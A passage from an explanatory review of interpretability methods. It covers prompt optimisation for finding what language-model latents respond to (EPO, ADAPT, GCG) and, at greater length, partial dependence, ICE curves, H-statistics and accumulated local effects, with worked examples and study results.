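These percentages almost exactly match the paper's separate figures for the 102 latents from Gemma, so they seem to cover only that group. GPT-4o produced a prompt in the permitted range for only 75 of those latents. The new versions' advantage over ordinary EPO is also uncertain. EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%, and the interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%.

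A search that measures activations would be expected to beat a language model that has to guess from a description. More usefully, the search revealed that one of the automatically written descriptions of latents on Neuronpedia, a public website, was misleading. The latent responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o relied on the description and wrote prompts that activated the latent weakly, while EPO found prompts that activated it strongly.

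In another case, the dataset examples suggested that a latent responded to recent celebrities, but optimised prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The description was partly right but too narrow. The paper gives these as individual cases and doesn't estimate how many published descriptions have such errors.

### Better searches and the value of fluency

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined why these searches fail. They generated new swaps for prompts from earlier GCG runs and checked which ones raised the activation. Swaps with high gradient rankings were only slightly more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, although the largest improvements tended to come from near the top of the ranking. Some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, were ranked too low.

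In 62% of cases, prompts that began as text generated by a language model reached higher activations than prompts that began as random tokens. Even among runs from the same starting prompt, final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in the dataset.

The new method, ADAPT, therefore puts more effort into finding good starting points. It builds prompts by adding tokens that the language model considers likely and keeping the versions with the highest activations. It then improves them with two kinds of token swap, one guided by the gradient and the other by the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one prompt that does well early does not replace all the others.

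Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, with runs of about 80 seconds. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of latents, than EPO on 79%, and than BEAST, a method that builds prompts without using gradients, on 84%. The comparison measured only activation, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because much of its optimisation goes towards fluency. ADAPT's advantage over GCG is better evidence of a more effective search.

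The results also cast doubt on whether fluency is worth pursuing. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations, and larger penalties lowered them more. Three people, including one of the researchers, then rated prompts for 60 latents on how clearly they showed what the latent responds to. A moderate fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings of GCG's prompts. Prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, and most of those that activated the latent more strongly than the best dataset example were easy to interpret, even without a penalty. ADAPT's prompts got the best ratings overall.

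This suggests that the right words can reveal a latent's meaning even when they don't form a sentence. But the test was easier than interpreting an unknown latent, because the raters saw an explanation of each latent and examples from the dataset, so they only had to recognise a pattern they already knew. Fluency might help more when someone has to work out the meaning from the prompt alone. None of these studies asked people to predict a unit's activation on new text, as the user studies did with images.

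A search can also target several latents at once, which is difficult with a dataset if the combination is rare. Cardoso and colleagues maximised a latent for the Marvel films together with one for magnets. The resulting prompt contained "Stark magnet", and Stark is the surname of a Marvel character.

### Does the model process these prompts like ordinary text?

A garbled prompt may activate a unit by a different route from ordinary text. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, investigated a related question in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used GCG to find garbled prompts that looked completely different from ordinary ones but led the model to produce similar continuations, so that they could compare the two.

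The garbled prompts contained more tokens that were rare in the training data. For each layer, Melamed and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that used a small number of activations to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. These classifiers were highly accurate. In control tests, similar classifiers did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from other ordinary prompts, or from random ones.

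The researchers then converted each layer's activations into predictions of the next token to measure how the difference changed through the network. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and became similar again in the last few. Geirhos and colleagues saw a similar convergence between synthetic images and photographs in late layers.

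Different activations do not prove that the model uses a separate mechanism for garbled prompts. Melamed and colleagues zeroed the activations that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt, expecting this to affect the garbled prompts more. In most layers, zeroing them changed the model's predictions about equally for both.

The result also applies only indirectly to activation maximisation, because the search matched the model's output instead of maximising a unit and had no fluency term. EPO's more fluent prompts may produce more natural activations, but this study did not test them. A researcher could check this by comparing activations in the layers before the chosen unit on optimised prompts and on real text that activates the unit equally strongly.

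### Different datasets, different meanings

Searching real text for the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can also mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in BERT's final layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

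To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons and 33 random directions using four datasets. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the random selections. The patterns in the top examples were therefore mostly real features of the sentences. But the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the datasets.

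The random directions are a useful control. If they produce patterns as often as neurons do, a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is not evidence that the neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top examples from one dataset often come from the same small neighbourhood. Suppose questions about songs lie near (5, 10) and sentences about historical dates lie near (5, −10). A unit that measures only the first coordinate gives both an activation of about 5, although they have nothing in common. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there, and some annotators found patterns much more often than others.

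Some neurons did keep a meaning across all four datasets, in that certain words became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

Thompson and colleagues cite this study as a reason to optimise prompts, since the search is not limited to text in a dataset. Training data still affects the results, because the fluency term favours text that a language model has learned to expect. Different random starts can also lead to different kinds of prompt, much as different datasets led to different interpretations of neuron 221.

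## What does a partial dependence plot compute?

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes partial dependence as what a model would predict on average if an input had the same value for everyone. For a model that predicts heart disease, the input might be age, with values of 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 80.

To define this exactly, let x₁ be the input of interest and X_C all the other inputs. The partial dependence of a model f on x₁ is

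PD(x₁) = E[f(x₁, X_C)],

where E stands for the average over the distribution of the other inputs, while x₁ stays at a chosen value. For the toy unit at the start, an integral gave this average exactly, because the distribution was known. With real data, researchers estimate it from n rows:

PD(x₁) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x₁, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the other inputs of row i. The procedure has four steps:

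1. Choose a list of values for the input, called the grid.
2. Overwrite the input with the first grid value in every row, and leave everything else in the row as it was.
3. Run the model on every row and average the outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other grid values, and join the averages with a line.

Computing the curve takes one prediction per row for each grid value. Padmanabhan and colleagues' dataset has 1,189 patients, so a curve with seven ages takes 8,323 predictions. In a neural network, each prediction is one forward pass. *Greedy Function Approximation* suggests using only a sample of the rows when the dataset is large.

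For models built from decision trees, *Woodelf++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) uses the structure of the trees to compute the same averages up to 100,000 times faster than standard software on a dataset of 400,000 rows. A deep network has no such structure, so it still needs the full number of forward passes.

### A worked example

Take the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁x₂

and a dataset of three rows, in which x₂ is −1, 0 and 2. The grid for x₁ is 0, 1 and 2. Three grid values and three rows make nine predictions:

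| Row | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4/3 |

The bottom line is the partial dependence curve, which rises by 4/3 for each unit of x₁. The model equals x₁(1 + x₂) and x₂ averages 1/3, so algebra also gives x₁(1 + 1/3) = 4x₁/3.

Each of the three lines above it is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the prediction for one row would change if only x₁ changed. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced plots of these curves and pointed out that partial dependence is their average. Friedman had already suggested a similar check, drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows to see how much they differ from the average. In the example they differ a lot. One row doesn't respond to x₁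 at all, another responds more than twice as strongly as the average, and none has the average slope of 4/3.

These curves are easy to compare because they all start at 0, but curves rarely do so in practice. Suppose the model also contains the term 30x₂. The ICE curves now start at −30, 0 and 60, and on a plot tall enough to show all three, rises of 0, 2 and 6 are hard to tell apart. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre the curves by subtracting from each one its value at a reference point. They found that the lowest or highest observed value of the input usually makes the best reference point. Here, centring at x₁ = 0 removes the 30x₂ term and restores the numbers in the table. When the reference point is the lowest value, the height of a centred curve at the right-hand edge is the total effect of moving that row's input across its whole range.

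### When the average is exact and when it is flat

Suppose the effect of x₁ is additive, meaning that the model is a sum of one function of x₁ and another function of everything else:

f(x) = g(x₁) + h(x_C).

Averaging over the other inputs leaves g(x₁) alone and turns h(x_C) into a constant, so

PD(x₁) = g(x₁) + constant.

The curve therefore has exactly the right shape, however complicated g is. The ICE curves all have this shape too and differ only in height. The result holds even if x₁ is correlated with the other inputs. Averaging the predictions only over rows that actually have a given value of x₁ would not give the same result, because the other inputs may also differ between those rows and the rest.

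If the effect is multiplicative instead, f(x) = g(x₁)h(x_C), the average is

PD(x₁) = g(x₁) × E[h(X_C)].

In *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) use both results to work out what curve a network should have when part of the true relationship is known. In the multiplicative case, the curve is g(x₁) multiplied by the average of h, so it is upside down compared with g if that average is negative, and flat if it is zero. Friedman's claim that partial dependence describes the effect of x₁ completely in the multiplicative case as well as the additive one therefore needs qualifying.

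A simple example is f = x₁x₂, with three rows in which x₂ is −1, 0 and 1. The ICE curves for x₁ have slopes of −1, 0 and 1, which average to zero, so the partial dependence curve is flat even though x₁ affects the prediction in two of the three rows. If importance were measured by how much the partial dependence curve varies, x₁ would score zero. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) describes the same cancellation and uses ICE curves instead.

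A flat partial dependence curve can thus mean that the input has no effect or that its effects cancel out. The ICE curves distinguish the two cases, since they are all flat in the first and slope in different directions in the second. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated data in which the effect of x₂ depended on the sign of x₃:

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ (the last term only if x₃ ≥ 0) + noise.

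The slope for x₂ is 5 when x₃ is at least zero and −5 when x₃ is negative, and each case occurs about half the time. For a model made of many small decision trees and trained on 1,000 rows, the partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat, while the ICE plot showed one bundle of rising lines and one of falling lines.

### Flat and misleading curves in real data

The same pattern appeared in a clinical trial on depression. Goldstein and colleagues took 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and trained a model to predict their depression scores after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other facts about them. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, which suggests that the choice of treatment doesn't matter, but the ICE curves crossed. Switching treatment changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, a range that covers almost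 20% of the scores observed in the trial. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that part of the reason was that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

Another example used a small neural network to predict tasters' ratings of about 5,000 white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The partial dependence curve rose steadily with pH. This matched the network's behaviour for high-alcohol wines, but for many low-alcohol wines, the predicted rating fell as pH rose.

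These plots describe what a model has learned, and a flexible model trained on 156 people can easily learn an interaction that isn't real. Goldstein and colleagues proposed a visual test for this. They created 19 artificial datasets from a model with no interaction between the chosen input and the others, trained a new model on each, and placed the real ICE plot at random among the 19 new ones. A viewer guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. They judged that the treatment plot stood out clearly but the wine plot was easy to confuse with another, so they called the evidence for the pH interaction modest.

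With thousands of rows, the lines in an ICE plot merge into a solid block, so researchers usually plot only a random sample. ICE plots also show that an input interacts with others without showing which ones. Colouring the lines by a second input helps if one guesses the right input. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) automates the search by splitting the data into regions where the curves are more alike. In the simulated example, a split at x₃ = 0 would replace one flat average with two accurate ones, with slopes of −5 and 5.

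### Two inputs at once

Partial dependence works the same way for a pair of inputs. One overwrites both in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for every combination of grid values. The result is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map or contour plot. For f = x₁x₂, the surface shows the whole function, including the effect that the single curve did not show.

In *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, one such surface shows how predicted bicycle rentals depend on temperature and humidity. Both affect the prediction below 20 °C, but above that it depends mainly on humidity. *Greedy Function Approximation* describes a model trained on 13,317 garnets to predict their titanium content from other chemicals. When the gallium content was very low, zirconium made little difference to the prediction, and vice versa.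 The effect of each grew as the other increased.

The amount of computation grows quickly, because a pair of inputs with k grid values each needs k² combinations. Claes and colleagues used 256 values for single inputs but only a 25 by 25 grid for pairs, which is 625 combinations. The number of pairs also grows, from 45 for 10 inputs to 1,225 for 50. Each surface is still an average over the remaining inputs, so if f = x₁x₂x₃ and x₃ averages zero, the surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat.

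### Measuring interaction with the H-statistic

With so many pairs, it helps to have a number that says which ones are worth plotting. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed the H-statistic, which compares the surface for two inputs with the sum of their separate curves. First, shift each curve and the surface up or down so that they average zero over the data. If inputs j and k don't interact, then

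PD_jk(x_j, x_k) = PD_j(x_j) + PD_k(x_k).

The statistic measures how far the model departs from this:

H²_jk = Σᵢ [PD_jk(x_ij, x_ik) − PD_j(x_ij) − PD_k(x_ik)]² / Σᵢ PD_jk(x_ij, x_ik)²,

where x_ij is the value of input j in row i, and both sums run over the rows of the data. The top adds up what remains of the surface after subtracting the two curves, and the bottom adds up the variation of the whole surface.

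A value of 0 means there is no interaction, so the two single curves contain all the information in the surface. A value of 1 normally means that both single curves are flat and the pair affects the output only through the interaction, as with x₁x₂ when both inputs average zero. Values above 1 can occur, mainly when inputs are correlated.

For the worked example, x₁ + x₁x₂, suppose the data contain each of the nine combinations of x₁ = 0, 1, 2 and x₂ = −1, 0, 2 once. Subtracting the two curves from the centred surface leaves (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1/3). The squares of this remainder sum to 28/3, and those of the centred surface sum to 34. H² is therefore about 0.27, which means the interaction accounts for about 27% of the surface's variation.

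H² is relative to the combined effect of the two inputs, and this can make it hard to interpret. *Feature Interaction*, another chapter of the online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an example with four predicted house prices:

| | Small house | Big house |
|---|---|---|
| Bad location | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Good location | 200,000 | 400,000 |

A big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in a bad location and 200,000 more in a good one. If the four kinds of house are equally common, H² is only 0.07, because size and location have large effects of their own. But the function 0.001x₁x₂ has an H² of 1 when both inputs average zero, even though its output hardly changes.

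Ranking pairs by H² can therefore put trivial interactions above large ones. The documentation of hstats, a software package for these statistics, recommends leaving out the denominator when comparing pairs, which gives the strength of the interaction in the units of the prediction. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, tested this on simulated data with known interactions. On average, the 15 highest-ranked pairs included 48% of the true interactions with the denominator and 88% without it. H² is still the right number for judging whether two single curves adequately summarise a particular pair.

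Friedman and Popescu also defined a version that measures how strongly one input interacts with all the others. It compares the model's prediction with the sum of two partial dependence functions, one for that input and one for all the other inputs together. The denominator is the same for every input, so the values can be compared across inputs. A common approach is to compute this version first and then examine pairs only for the inputs with the highest values.

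Computing H takes many predictions because its sums use the partial dependence at every row of the data, not just at a few grid values. For n rows, a single pair can take up to 2n² predictions. By default, hstats uses a sample of 500 rows, which limits this to about half a million predictions but makes the result vary with the sample.

H is almost never exactly zero for a trained model, even if the real relationship has no interactions, because the model also fits some of the noise in its data. To account for this, Friedman and Popescu simulated outcomes without interactions, retrained the model on them many times, and checked whether the original H was higher than the values from these runs. This takes a lot of computation for a large network. Gao and Sun train only two models, on separate parts of the data, and check whether an interaction found in one also appears in the other. In French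 motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of that pattern. It reproduced only 3% of the fifth strongest, between the vehicle's age and the region.

### Choosing the grid, the rows and the output

An even grid spaces its values equally between the lowest and highest in the data. A quantile grid puts an equal share of the rows between neighbouring values. If incomes in a dataset run from 0 to 2 million but 99% are below 200,000, an even grid of ten values has only one value, zero, below 200,000, and the other nine describe the richest 1%. A quantile grid would put most of its values below 200,000. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, repeat the recommendation to use quantiles. However, a quantile grid can miss a sudden change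 in a range with little data, because its values there are far apart and the line between them is only a guess. Friedman's plots have marks along the bottom that divide the rows into tenths, so readers can see how much data lies behind each part of the curve. An input with categories, such as chest pain type, needs no grid, and its plot is a bar chart with one bar per category.

How many rows to average over depends on how much the ICE curves differ. If the effect is additive, even a single row gives the right shape. Otherwise, the random error from sampling rows shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many rows.

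For a classifier, one must also choose whether to plot the probability p or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This choice can affect whether features appear to interact. Suppose a model's log-odds are x₁ + x₂, which is additive, and x₂ is 0 in one row and 4 in another. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the log-odds in both rows. The probability rises from 50% to 73% in the first row, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% in the second, because it is already close to 100%. The ICE curves are parallel for log-odds but not for probabilities, and the H-statistic is zero only for log-odds.

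Averaging probabilities also gives a different result from averaging log-odds. At x₁ = 0, the two rows have a mean probability of 74%, but their mean log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88%. With more than two classes, the probability curve for one class may also rise because the scores for other classes fall, which is the same problem as in activation maximisation.

Papers differ in the scale they use for the model's output. Friedman plotted class scores on a logarithmic scale, Gao and Sun measure interactions in log-odds, and Padmanabhan and colleagues show doctors probabilities. Log-odds or raw scores are better for finding out how a network combines its inputs, because restricting the output to between 0 and 1 can itself create interactions. Probabilities better show how much a change in an input would matter to the people affected by the prediction.

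## When does a partial dependence curve mislead?

Partial dependence overwrites one input in every row and leaves the others unchanged, which can create rows that would never occur. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives age and job tenure as an example. If we set everyone's tenure to 30 years, the data will contain 25-year-olds who joined their firm before they were born. The model still predicts a wage for them, extrapolating to a combination of inputs that doesn't occur in its data, and that wage goes into the average.

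Suppose x₁ and x₂ each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Among rows with x₁ = 2, x₂ has a mean of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. To compute partial dependence at x₁ = 2, we set x₁ to 2 in every row, including rows where x₂ is −1. About 16% of all rows have an x₂ of −1 or lower, but only about one in 15 billion real rows with x₁ = 2 would, because −1 is 2.8 below the mean for those rows, or about 6.4 standard deviations.

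Most of the pairs in the average are unusual. At x₁ = 2, about 83% of the rows have an x₂ more than two of these standard deviations from 1.8.

Training does little to control what a model predicts for rows unlike the training data. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022) point out in *DALE* that a model can behave in any way outside the region the data covers without raising its training loss. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem either, because the test rows come from the same distribution as the training rows.

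In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) demonstrated this with 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁ and an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂². He first fitted a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions and predicts one value for each. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values. For example, suppose one region contains all points with x₂ near 0.9. The real points there also have x₁ near 0.9, so the tree predicts about 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. It makes the same prediction at (0.2, 0.9), where the correct value is 1.01.

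Apley then added noise to the outcome and fitted a neural network with ten hidden units, repeating the experiment on 50 new datasets. The networks were about as accurate as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that people can also deliberately manipulate partial dependence plots.

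### Accumulated local effects

Averaging predictions only over real rows with roughly the chosen value of x₁ avoids extrapolation but mixes up the effects of different inputs. In Apley's example, rows with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so the curve for x₁ would include much of the effect of x₂.

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. To compute an ALE curve for x₁:

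1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals, usually with an equal number of rows in each.
2. For each row, make two predictions, one with x₁ at the upper end of the row's interval and one with x₁ at the lower end. Keep the other inputs as they are.
3. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one, and average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the left to get the height of the curve at the end of each interval.
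5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Each row moves only within its own interval, so it stays close to the real data. The subtraction removes the part of the prediction that depends only on the other inputs. For x₁ + x₂², the x₂² cancels, leaving only the change in x₁.

As the intervals become narrower, the procedure approaches

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant,

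where the integral runs from the lowest value of x₁ up to the chosen one. The expression inside it is the model's average slope among rows with x₁ = z.

With the two correlated inputs from before, take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂.

The model's slope with respect to x₁ is 1 + x₂. Partial dependence averages this slope over all rows, where x₂ has a mean of 0, so the curve has a slope of 1 everywhere. ALE averages it only over rows with similar values of x₁, where x₂ has a mean of 0.9x₁, so its slope is 1 + 0.9x₁. Adding up these slopes along x₁ gives x₁ + 0.45x₁², and centring subtracts 0.45 because x₁² averages 1. The table also includes the simple average over real rows.

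| Curve for x₁ | Centred formula | Value at x₁ = 2 | Rise from x₁ = 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| ALE | x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1) | 3.35 | 3.8 |
| Average over real rows | x₁ + 1.305(x₁² − 1) | 5.92 | 7.22 |

### Different questions, different answers

Partial dependence and ALE disagree here, but neither is wrong. The formula for f holds everywhere, so unusual pairs of inputs cause no errors. Partial dependence gives the average output we would get if every row had x₁ = 2 and kept its own x₂. ALE adds up the effects of small changes in x₁, each measured on rows whose x₁ is already close to where the change is made.

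Near x₁ = 2, the average slope across the real rows is 2.8. The ALE curve has this slope, while the partial dependence curve has a slope of 1, so ALE is the better guide to small changes for typical rows. But its total rise of 3.8 combines slopes from different rows, so it may not match the change in the prediction when a single row moves from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2. The prediction would rise by 2 for a row with x₂ = 0 and by 5.6 for a row with x₂ = 1.8.

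Researchers disagree about whether partial dependence or ALE gives the better summary. If x₂ always equals x₁ in the earlier toy unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), partial dependence is still x₁²/2, as with independent inputs. The ALE curve is flat up to x₁ = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 1, matching the unit's response to x₁ on real rows. Gkolemis and colleagues, who use a mirror image of this example, call the curved partial dependence result incorrect. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* cites an argument by the statistician Ulrike Grömping that partial dependence is conceptually sounder than ALE. For f = x₁x₂ with correlated inputs, partial dependence is flat and ALE is a parabola, and Apley wrote that it was unclear which was more meaningful. With such a strong interaction, he advised looking at both inputs together.

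For a known function, the two curves can have different shapes only if x₁ is correlated with other inputs and also interacts with them. If f is additive, both curves have the right shape, however correlated the inputs are. If x₁ is independent of the other inputs, averaging over nearby rows gives the same slope as averaging over all rows.

A large difference between a fitted model's partial dependence and ALE curves is therefore a useful warning, but it could mean either that the model learned a real interaction, as in the example, or that it behaves strangely where it had no data. We can't tell which from the curves alone. Sometimes the curves barely differ. When Apley trained a model on census data from 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, the two plots were nearly identical.

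### Taking the slopes from the network

ALE still extrapolates a little, because it moves rows to the ends of their intervals. Narrower intervals reduce this but leave fewer rows in each, so the averages become noisier. Gkolemis and colleagues developed Differential Accumulated Local Effects (DALE) to avoid moving the rows at all. It uses the network's gradient at each real row:

DALE(x₁) = Δ × (sum of the average gradients in all intervals up to x₁),

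where Δ is the width of an interval and the gradient is the one with respect to x₁. As with ALE, the curve can then be centred.

For the function above, take a row with x₂ = 1.5 and x₁ = 1.8, which falls in the interval from 1.5 to 2. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which DALE multiplies by the interval's width of 0.5 to get 1.25. ALE gets the same number from f(2, 1.5) − f(1.5, 1.5), but it needs two artificial rows.

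One backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every input, so the same passes provide the curves for all inputs. A user can also change the width of the intervals without running the network again. For a network with 711,681 parameters that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, Gkolemis and colleagues computed the curves for all 11 inputs in 1.39 seconds with DALE and 10.9 seconds with ALE.

They also compared the two methods on an artificial function that changed sharply away from the data. They divided the mean squared error by the variance of the true curve, so a flat line through the average would score 1. ALE scored 0.78 with five intervals and 22 with two, while DALE scored 0.1 or less with small numbers of intervals. With 50 intervals, both curves were noisy and inaccurate. The researchers designed this function so that extrapolation would produce large errors, so the gap may be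 smaller for ordinary models.

The bicycle network gave a similar result for the hour of the day. With 25 intervals, DALE's error was 0.03 and ALE's was 0.79. The true curve was unknown, so these errors are distances from a curve with 200 intervals, where the two methods almost agreed. For the other inputs, the number of intervals made little difference.

DALE, however, misses changes between the rows. Suppose the toy unit receives a row with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, and the interval for x₁ runs from 0 to 1. The unit is inactive at that point, so the gradient is 0 and DALE records no change, although moving x₁ from 0 to 1 would raise the activation by 0.5. Gkolemis and colleagues proved that DALE is unbiased if the model is linear in the chosen input within each interval, and noted that it can be biased otherwise.

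DALE also has a version for pairs of inputs, which uses second derivatives. In a network made only of ReLU units, these are zero almost everywhere, so this version would miss interactions like the one in the toy unit. DALE's speed depends on access to gradients, so an auditor who can only query a model would have to use ordinary ALE.

### How large the errors are

A curve computed from a fitted model can differ from the true curve for several reasons. Heiß and colleagues divided the error into four parts:

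- **Model bias:** the model is wrong in the same direction each time someone trains it on new data.
- **Estimation bias:** the procedure for computing the curve is systematically off, for example because some ALE intervals contain no rows.
- **Model variance:** training on a different sample gives a different model.
- **Estimation variance:** averaging over a different set of rows gives a different curve for the same model.

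The mean squared error is the square of the sum of the two biases, plus the two variances. The estimation variance depends on the total number of rows for partial dependence, but on the much smaller number of rows in each interval for ALE.

Heiß and colleagues then ran simulations in which they knew the true function. One of their three settings used the function f from the example above, with the same correlation of 0.9 and two extra inputs that had no effect. The other two settings had independent inputs. They tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth functions of single inputs and of pairs. They tuned one version of each to predict well and deliberately overfitted another.

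For each combination, they generated new data and trained a new model 30 times, using either 1,250 or 10,000 rows. They computed the curves in three ways. The first used the same rows for training and for the curve. The second used 80% of the rows for training and the other 20% for the curve. The third used five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the data in turn to compute a curve and then averaging the five curves.

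The table gives the mean squared errors for x₁ in the correlated setting with 1,250 rows. Each method is compared with its own true curve, so ALE's error does not depend on how much it differs from partial dependence.

| Tuned model | Data used for the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Training data | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| XGBoost | Held-out fifth | 0.301 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost | Cross-validation | 0.295 | 0.032 |
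| Additive model | Training data | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Additive model | Held-out fifth | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Additive model | Cross-validation | 0.005 | 0.010 |

With XGBoost and training data, the partial dependence error was about 17 times the ALE error. About 96% of the partial dependence error was bias, so averaging over more rows or retraining the model would hardly help. Collecting more data helped only partly. With 10,000 rows and a held-out fifth, the partial dependence error fell from 0.30 to 0.18, while the ALE error fell from 0.047 to 0.005. Extrapolation bias would explain this, because new rows from the same distribution rarely fall in the empty regions.

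The additive model had the same correlated inputs but a partial dependence error of only 0.005. Its smooth functions match the form of the true function, so it can extrapolate well. Correlation therefore makes a partial dependence curve inaccurate only if the model is also wrong about the input combinations that the correlation makes rare.

With independent inputs, partial dependence was often more accurate than ALE. In one such setting, the held-out error for a tuned XGBoost model was 0.042 for partial dependence and 0.141 for ALE. Both methods have the same true curve in this case, so their errors can be compared directly. These results broadly support the advice in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) to use partial dependence for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones.

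The study also examined whether to compute the curves on training data or held-out data. Heiß and colleagues found that using training data added negligible bias, even for overfitted models, although held-out data is cleaner in theory because a model may behave differently on rows it has already seen. The number of rows mattered more. If a fifth of 1,250 rows is held out, ALE with about 100 intervals has only two or three held-out rows per interval. They therefore consider training data safe and often preferable, and recommend cross-validation especially when a model may be overfitted. For an overfitted XGBoost model in one setting, cross-validation reduced the variance of a partial dependence curve from 0.086 to 0.046.

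None of the models in this study was a deep network, and all three settings had few inputs. A tree's predictions level off outside the data, while a ReLU network's usually continue along a slope. Apley's experiment shows that small networks can have the same problem, but the size of the error in a large network is unknown.

### Separate curves for separate regions

ALE reduces extrapolation but, like partial dependence, can average out interactions. Separate curves for different regions of the data are therefore useful with both methods. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) chooses the regions with a decision tree. It measures how far the centred ICE curves are from their average, then tries splitting the rows at different values of each of the other inputs. It keeps the split that leaves the curves closest to their group averages, and can split each group again until further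 splits bring no improvement.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrated this with a function in which the slope for x₂ depends on two other inputs:

| | x₁ ≤ 0 | x₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 0 | 8 | 16 |
| x₃ = 1 | −8 | 0 |

The four groups are about equally common, so the overall partial dependence curve has a slope of 4, which is wrong for all of them. Splitting on x₃ first gives average slopes of 12 and −4 and removes 80% of the variance between the slopes, while splitting on x₁ first would remove only 20%. The method would choose x₃, and a further split on x₁ would recover all four slopes. The size of each improvement also indicates how strong the interaction is. Herbinger and colleagues proved that their measure depends only on interactions, so an effect that is the same for every row cannot cause a split, however strong it is.

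REPID produces different regions for each input, which makes it hard to describe a model with several inputs of interest. It also relies on partial dependence, so it can extrapolate. The GADGET framework, introduced in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, finds one set of regions for several inputs and can use ALE instead of partial dependence. In one of the paper's examples, the hour affected predicted bicycle rentals differently on working days than on other days, which the overall curve did not show.

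Using more regions gives more accurate summaries of their rows, but also more plots to read, each based on less data. The GADGET paper includes a test that shuffles data to help distinguish real interactions from spurious ones.

### When a curve shows cause and effect

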